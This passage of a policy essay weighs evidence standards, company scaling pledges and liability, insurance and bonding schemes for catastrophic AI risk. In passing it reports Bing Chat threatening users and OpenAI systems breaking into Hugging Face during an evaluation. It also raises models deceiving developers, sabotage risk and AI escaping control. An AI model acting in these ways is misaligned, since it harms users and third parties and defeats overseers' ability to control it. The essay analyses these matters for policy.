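In reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would meet it. Companies hold much of that evidence and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded.

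Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now. Their 15 suggestions include registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. Courts could compare a firm's documents with those of its competitors, so that a careless firm would stand out.

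The two positions are closer than they look, because a legislature can apply the high standard to the ban and not to the monitoring. If it demanded strong evidence before funding any tests, nothing could change the sceptic's estimate of 0.1%. Casper and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the downside of a requirement such as registration "practically negligible", because they weigh it against many risks of disputed size. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. That is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

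### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Companies have been trying if-then commitments for about three years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched dangerous capabilities with increasingly strict safeguards. An early version committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

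Part of this approach worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these and other stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution but had only a weak case for asking competitors or governments to do the same.

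In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may be less safe. The company now commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. "Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could automate the work of a top research team in a field important to international security.

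Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than it sounded. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, at first only in an extreme emergency but, from the second version on, whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also note that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

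Williams and Freund may be right about honesty, but the change weakens the worried expert's reason for accepting monitoring, which was that a ban would follow an alarm. At p = 25%, monitoring beats an immediate ban only if the chance that an alarm leads to a ban is above about 74%, and it beats the moderate duty only if that chance is above about 62%. A voluntary pledge with an escape clause probably doesn't justify that much confidence. Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, warned in 2024 that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

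Uncertainty about thresholds can discourage cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players could avert a disaster only if their combined contributions reached a threshold. When they didn't know the threshold, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file if-then plans with a public registry, stating what would make them act and what they would do. They could do this without agreeing on p, and each would know more about what the others intended. However, they might not follow their plans unless failing to do so had consequences.

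In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company described the delay as proactive, not a response to an incident. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. So a company can pause without having pledged to, and investors will not necessarily punish it. But the public can't rely on voluntary delays, because the company is free to end them or never start them.

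The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI systems can help build their successors. According to Nolan, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The wait would apply whether or not anyone had shown the model to be dangerous, so slow tests would have more time to finish. People would still have to agree on what counts as significantly more powerful.

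### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra. It paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and tightened protection of the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

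OpenAI then added more restrictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and a hold on the company's largest planned run of that kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI thus accepted delay and extra computing while its evaluations were still preliminary, and the purpose of a buffer is to prompt action at that stage.

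But OpenAI did not stop development for long. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to make Astra generally available because he opposed keeping powerful models for "a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, and AFP reported that the company began releasing it two days later. According to OpenAI's release announcement, the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

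Whether this honoured the original commitment depends on how well those safeguards work. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer quoted OpenAI's rule as allowing the company to keep developing a model only if it scored High or lower with safeguards in place. If Astra's safeguards reduce its risk to High, OpenAI could have continued even under that rule. But it would have been judging its own safeguards with a strong commercial reason to release the model.

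The Hugging Face attack raises doubts about the threshold itself. In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI systems other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those systems were rated below Critical, since Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The lower rating may have been correct, because Hugging Face may not have been well protected. Even so, the test missed models that could break into another company, which is some reason to doubt that monitoring would catch 90% of catastrophes.

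### Have companies moved their thresholds?

According to a photo caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure. The caption gives no source for this count, so looking at individual companies is safer.

Anthropic publishes a list of its policy changes, some of which tighten its rules and some of which loosen them. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests. The same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In 2025 Anthropic added another for models that help state weapons programmes. In May of that year, the month its stricter safeguards first applied, it also narrowed the group of insiders against whom it had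 to protect its model weights, arguing that insider theft contributed little to the risks in question.

The clearest loosening came in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that partly addressed this, but it no longer had to give the full explanation.

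OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The timing is suspicious, but the company was also strengthening its monitoring, and the new thresholds may not be higher.

Some revision seems reasonable, because people who set thresholds years in advance will get some of them wrong. But people also get used to warning signs. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that seems to deceive its developers. AI models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause, as they would have promised to. A sceptic could reply that the 2020 list would have produced a false alarm, because these signs appeared without a catastrophe. A worried expert would answer that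 the catastrophe may not have happened yet. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring someone other than the developer to approve any change to a threshold, and by barring changes while a model is being evaluated against it.

### Sunset and review clauses

Laws can also loosen when evidence arrives. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause keeps the law in force but obliges someone to reconsider it. The US Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause, then let the ban lapse in 2004. The EU AI Act is more flexible because it lets the European Commission adjust the computing threshold for the strictest duties as technology changes.

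The choice between the two clauses matters most when a legislature is deadlocked. The law then expires if it has a sunset clause, which favours the sceptic, but stays in force if it has only a review clause, which favours the worried expert.

Reviewing the ban after an alarm could make monitoring more attractive to the sceptic, who objects mainly to the losses from false alarms. Suppose the ban lasts only until a slower, better test is complete, and causes a loss of 20 units by then. The second test clears 80% of harmless technologies and wrongly clears 5% of dangerous ones. The sceptic's expected loss from monitoring falls from 1.39 units to about 0.8, below the 1 unit she expects to lose with no duty. The worried expert's rises from about 48 to 58, still far below the 100 units for an immediate ban. Monitoring is now the best option by both estimates, which it was not when the ban was permanent.

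A clean test result should also change the worried expert's mind. If the tests catch 90% of catastrophes and no alarm sounds, her estimate falls from 25% to about 3.3%, too low to justify the ban. The legislature could therefore promise developers lighter duties after a clean result, as well as stricter ones after an alarm. But the result covers only the systems tested, so a much more capable model would need new tests. For the same reason, the worried expert should want a ban to end when a model passes a test, not merely because a date has arrived.

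## Liability, insurance and bonds

A legislature could also let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any catastrophe they cause. This seems to avoid the dispute over p, because nobody in government has to decide whose estimate is right. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a firm that puts its probability at 0.1% expects to pay 1 unit on average and has little reason to object, while a firm that puts it at 25% expects to pay 250 units and has a strong reason to be careful.

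### How a liable firm decides

Suppose the moderate duty becomes voluntary. Testing and reporting still cost 1 unit and halve p. A firm that would have to pay the full 1,000 reduces its expected liability by 500p, so it takes the precaution if it estimates that p is above 0.2%. The regulator's break-even point is the same, but each firm now decides using its own estimate. The sceptical firm does nothing, and if it turns out to be wrong, it compensates the survivors only after the catastrophe has happened.

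Few firms could pay for a catastrophe. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay *judgment-proof*. If a firm has assets of 50 units, bankruptcy limits its loss to 50, and the precaution saves it only 25p, so it will act only if it puts the risk above 4%. Two firms with equally dangerous technology that both put the risk at 1% would therefore behave differently if one was rich and the other poor.

Limited assets also affect whether a firm goes ahead with a technology. Suppose the worried firm would earn 10 units from its technology and puts the chance of catastrophe at 12.5% with the precaution. If it had to pay for the harm in full, it would expect to lose 126 units, including the cost of the precaution, and would abandon the technology. With assets of only 50 units, it expects to lose 7.25, which is less than it would earn, so it goes ahead.

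So we learn little about a firm's beliefs from its willingness to accept liability, unless it could actually pay. A refusal is ambiguous too. The firm may expect courts to blame it for harm it didn't cause, or its owners may dislike even a tiny chance of ruin. (These calculations assume strict liability, under which the firm pays even if it was careful. Under negligence law, victims would also have to prove a lack of reasonable care, the standard in the vetoed SB 1047.)

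### Compulsory insurance

A legislature can deal with developers' limited assets by requiring every developer to insure against the full 1,000 units. Suppose an insurer puts the risk at 1%. Ignoring overheads, it charges 10 units without the precaution and 5 with it. The sceptical firm can now save 5 units by spending 1, so it takes the precaution even though it still thinks p is 0.1%.

Insurance replaces the firm's estimate of the risk with that of an insurer, which has its own money at stake. LawAI points out that insurers have commercial reasons to promote safety. Lower risks let them cut premiums and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, they gain from every loss the customer avoids. Car insurers offer safety training and monitor driving for these reasons. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that auditors chosen by AI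 developers have a conflict of interest, while insurers would back their assessments with their own capital.

But the sceptical firm values cover with the precaution at only half a unit and has to pay 5. It will see the difference as a charge for someone else's pessimism and shop around, and competition will give the most optimistic insurer the most influence. Suppose nine insurers put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 0.1%. The optimistic insurer will sell cover for 1 unit, or for 0.5 with the precaution. The precaution costs 1 unit and would cut the premium by only half a unit, so the firm buys the 1-unit policy and skips the precaution.

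An insurer can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. If the insurer that puts the risk at 1% could pay only 200 units, it would charge 2 without the precaution and 1 with it. That discount would be no larger than the cost of the precaution, so it would not encourage the firm to take the precaution. Someone therefore has to check that insurers hold enough capital.

The insurer also has to know whether the firm takes the precaution. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models or whether the controls they describe exist. An insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones charges both the same, so taking precautions doesn't lower a firm's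 premium. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says insurers never developed a good way to verify what their customers do.

### Assurance bonds

In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), the ecological economist Robert Costanza and the economist Charles Perrings proposed that a firm deposit money before it starts a risky activity. The deposit equals the best current estimate of the largest damage the activity could do, and it earns interest. The firm gets the deposit back when it can show that the worst case has not happened, or part of it if it shows that the worst case is less bad than feared. If damage occurs, the government uses the deposit for repairs and compensation. The firm bears the burden of proof, as under the Wingspread statement, but it can operate while it gathers the evidence.

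The bond depends on the size of the worst loss, so officials can set it without estimating p. They do need to agree on that size, here 1,000 units, which experts may also dispute. A fixed bond solves only the problem of limited assets, because a firm that would forfeit 1,000 units still takes the precaution only if its own estimate of p is above 0.2%.

Officials can avoid this problem by varying the size of the bond. Suppose a firm could earn 2 percentage points more a year by investing the money elsewhere. A bond of 1,000 units then costs it 20 units a year, whatever anyone believes about p. If officials cut the bond to 900 for firms that test and report, a firm saves 2 units a year by spending 1 on testing and reporting, so even a firm certain that the technology was safe would do both.

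A firm with assets of 50 cannot post a bond of 1,000 unless someone lends it the rest, so requiring the bond could amount to a ban. No company could post a bond large enough to cover the worst catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley put the cost to the United States of a pandemic like Covid-19 at $16 trillion.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's best-known proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to make firms pay some damages for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to make the firm pay for it. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been such a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the risk the firm took.

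Take the firm with assets of 50 again, and suppose that the failures behind a catastrophe also cause smaller accidents costing 1 unit each, about 20 of them for every catastrophe. A catastrophe would leave 950 units unpaid. Spread over 20 accidents, that comes to 47.5 units of punitive damages each. If the precaution halves the number of small accidents as well as the chance of catastrophe, it now saves the firm 510p, because

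½ × (20 × 48.5 + 50) × p = 510p.

The firm takes the precaution if its estimate is above 0.196%, almost exactly the threshold for a firm that could pay for everything. If the firm paid only ordinary compensation for the small accidents, it would take the precaution only if its estimate were above 2.9%.

The court needs to know the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, but not p itself. Small accidents happen often enough to be counted, so the firm's opinion about catastrophe matters much less. If the chance of a small accident, based on the records, is 20%, even a firm that thinks catastrophe impossible expects to pay 9.7 units, and the precaution saves it nearly 5.

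However, experts could also disagree about the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes. A sceptic could say that there are 2,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, which would cut the punitive damages to about half a unit. A firm might also find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one. In addition, American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. With a limit of nine times, the firm in the example would need an estimate above 0.8%, which is still a big improvement on 4%.

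### How the United States insures nuclear power

In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this. Today the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although the Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

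The shared layer gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The limit on liability weakens the incentive for safety, just as a lack of assets does. If the law capped the liability of the regulator's firm at 100 units, the firm would take the precaution only if its estimate of the probability was above 2%.

| Arrangement | Whose estimate counts | Firm takes the precaution above |
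|---|---|---|
| Liability, firm can pay 1,000 | Firm's | 0.2% |
| Liability with a cap of 100 | Firm's | 2% |
| Liability, firm has assets of 50 | Firm's | 4% |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can pay 1,000 | Insurer's | 0.2% |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can pay 200 | Insurer's | 1% |
| Fixed bond of 1,000 | Firm's | 0.2% |

A cap is also a subsidy whose value depends on p. The loss exceeds the 100-unit cap by 900 units, so without the precaution the cap is worth 0.9 units to the firm by the sceptic's estimate and 225 by the worried expert's. An industry that believes disaster is very unlikely should be willing to give up its cap for very little. Nuclear operators can fairly answer that their lenders may care about a small chance of ruin even if the average loss is tiny.

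CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like this for AI, to cover large losses that hit many policyholders at once. But about 95 large reactors in the United States share the nuclear layer, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. If five developers shared a layer of $15.5 billion equally, each would owe $3.1 billion for an accident that another company might have caused.

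### Pricing attacks that have never happened

Before September 2001, commercial insurance policies in the United States generally covered terrorism. After the attacks, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, insurers began to exclude it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires them to offer cover and has the government share the largest losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how it works:

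- Treasury must certify an attack as terrorism, and insured losses for the year must exceed $200 million before the government pays anything.
- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance.
- The government pays 80% of the losses above that, until the total for government and insurers reaches $100 billion. Treasury then recovers some or all of its share through a surcharge on commercial policies.

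Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. So every year since 2017, Treasury has described an invented attack in detail and required all but small insurers to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while other attackers use malware against a large cloud provider. The insurers' estimates total about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from the cyberattack. Their estimates for the previous year's invented attack, in Newark, totalled only about $1.5 billion.

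Treasury asks what each attack would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. A regulator who can't settle on a value for p could still use the answers, because the size of the loss also affects her break-even points. If insurers told her that a catastrophe would cost 200 units instead of 1,000, the moderate duty would break even at a p of 1%.

### The same exercise for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government run a similar exercise for AI. They think insurers have skills that war games usually lack, since underwriters estimate losses for a living and lose money when they are wrong. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and more than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017. They add that many people in 2001 thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

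*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail. An agency's writers produce a specific story about an AI catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the authorities close the system. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story then estimate how likely it is and what it would cost. They also update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the two sets of figures, publishes them with the story and then commissions a new one. Because the two teams are separate, the writers can imagine the worst even if the underwriters then judge it almost impossible.

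The loss model is a standard one from insurance. If N(t) catastrophes of a given kind happen by time t, and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

If such events happen λ times a year on average and each costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. For example, if the underwriters expect an attack once in 200 years, at a cost of $20 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst who looks only at past events has a probability π of having thought of this attack. On average, she underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ, which is $70 million a year if π is 30%.

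This shows why imagining disasters can help, but only under demanding assumptions. The model treats events as arriving at a steady rate, so one attack doesn't make another more likely. As Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to other systems. The average loss must also be finite, which it isn't if the distribution of losses has a fat enough tail. The model assumes risk neutrality, so a certain loss of $100 million counts the same as a 1-in-200 chance of losing $20 billion. Finally, the stories must not overlap, because adding up ten versions of the subway attack would count much of the same danger ten times.

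The model also assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, which seems harder to defend. Insurers discover their mistakes from claims, and for AI catastrophes there are no claims. If underwriters all share a wrong idea about AI, more rounds will make them more confident without making them more accurate. Carpenter and colleagues worry that an AI system pursuing its own goals might deliberately choose a harm that nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

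The terrorism programme is also a precedent for only half of the proposal. It shows that insurers can estimate the cost of a hypothetical attack, but Treasury doesn't ask them how likely the attack is, and AI experts disagree mainly about likelihood. The Federal Insurance Office has used a commercial model that estimates the frequency of cyberattacks, such as a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system. But similar worms have spread before, including WannaCry in 2017. An underwriter asked how often AI systems will escape human control is in much the same position as Lohn's mostly ignorant expert. Underwriting might calm exaggerated fears about AI, as Carpenter and colleagues expect, but without better evidence it is hard to say which fears are exaggerated.

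### Losses that nobody can insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing 1 unit this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay 10 units, and the chance that it pays more than 20 is below 1 in 500. If the firms all rely on the same AI model and lose money only when it fails for everyone at once, the insurer still expects to pay 10 units, but it has a 1% chance of having to pay 1,000.

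In a comment to the US Treasury on its terrorism insurance programme, the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) warns that a single flaw discovered by AI could hit thousands of organisations that share the same infrastructure. It doubts that the market can handle this risk alone. In the Federal Insurance Office's model of a ransomware worm, 61 insurers together lose an average of $239 million a year, but $49 billion in the worst year in 1,000, about 200 times as much.

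Holding enough money to cover the worst year is expensive. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting 1,000 units at risk, the insurer has to add 50 to its premium. The regulator's firm would then pay 60 without the precaution or 55 with it. It would still take the precaution, but it would abandon any technology that earned it less than 56 units a year. Compulsory insurance can therefore become a ban even when the insurer puts the risk at only 1%.

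The government's terrorism insurance programme helps, but the Federal Insurance Office cites estimates of up to $625 billion in losses from a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack, more than six times the programme's cap. The programme covers only attacks by people who are trying to coerce the public or the government, so Treasury probably couldn't certify the result as terrorism if an AI system escaped control without anyone intending it.

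Catastrophe bonds could bring in more capital. They pay investors high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. However, Carpenter and colleagues note that investors also rely on records of past damage, which do not exist for AI.

An insurer that bases its premiums on what it expects to pay out will charge nothing for the risk of human extinction, the danger that worries people most, because no payment can follow it. Suppose the insurer puts the total risk of catastrophe at 1% but believes that nine catastrophes in ten would leave nobody to make a claim. Its premium covers only the remaining tenth, so it charges 1 unit without the precaution and half a unit with it. The sceptical firm would save only half a unit by taking the precaution, so it doesn't. Only costs that a firm bears beforehand, such as lost interest on a bond or punitive damages for an earlier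 accident, can affect how it treats the risk of extinction. A government could also tax developers by the amount of the expected harm, but it would have to choose a value for p.

### What insurers and legislatures did in 2025 and 2026

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by moving to exclude it from their policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state officials had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Many haven't used them yet, and most existing policies still cover AI because insurers wrote them before it became common. Some specialist insurers sell AI coverage. Munich Re, for example, did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. But these specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50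 million per customer.

The largest developers can't buy as much cover as they might need either. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI couldn't buy enough insurance for the lawsuits it could face, and EconoFact says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported cover at about $300 million, less than a third of the damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's SB 53. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

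These facts are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because most of the exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and much of the litigation is about matters such as copyright. But they suggest that if a legislature made catastrophe insurance compulsory now, there might be no insurer willing to sell it. CSIS gives an example of how effectively a lack of required insurance can restrict an activity. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require, and Iran's exports plummeted.

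Legislatures have done less. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws do not include carrying insurance. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models, while the AI LEAD Act, introduced the same year by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would have let people sue developers under product liability law. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. A separate EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, as they already are for other products, if it goes on sale after 8 December 2026.

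The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. A House committee voted 51 to 2 in January 2026 to extend it to 2034, and a Senate bill introduced in April would do the same.

CSIS would start with a national database of AI incidents, the cheapest of its proposals, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are. A record of small incidents can't establish the probability of extinction, but it might show how often minor failures turn into serious ones. A court would need some evidence of that to follow Weil's proposal.
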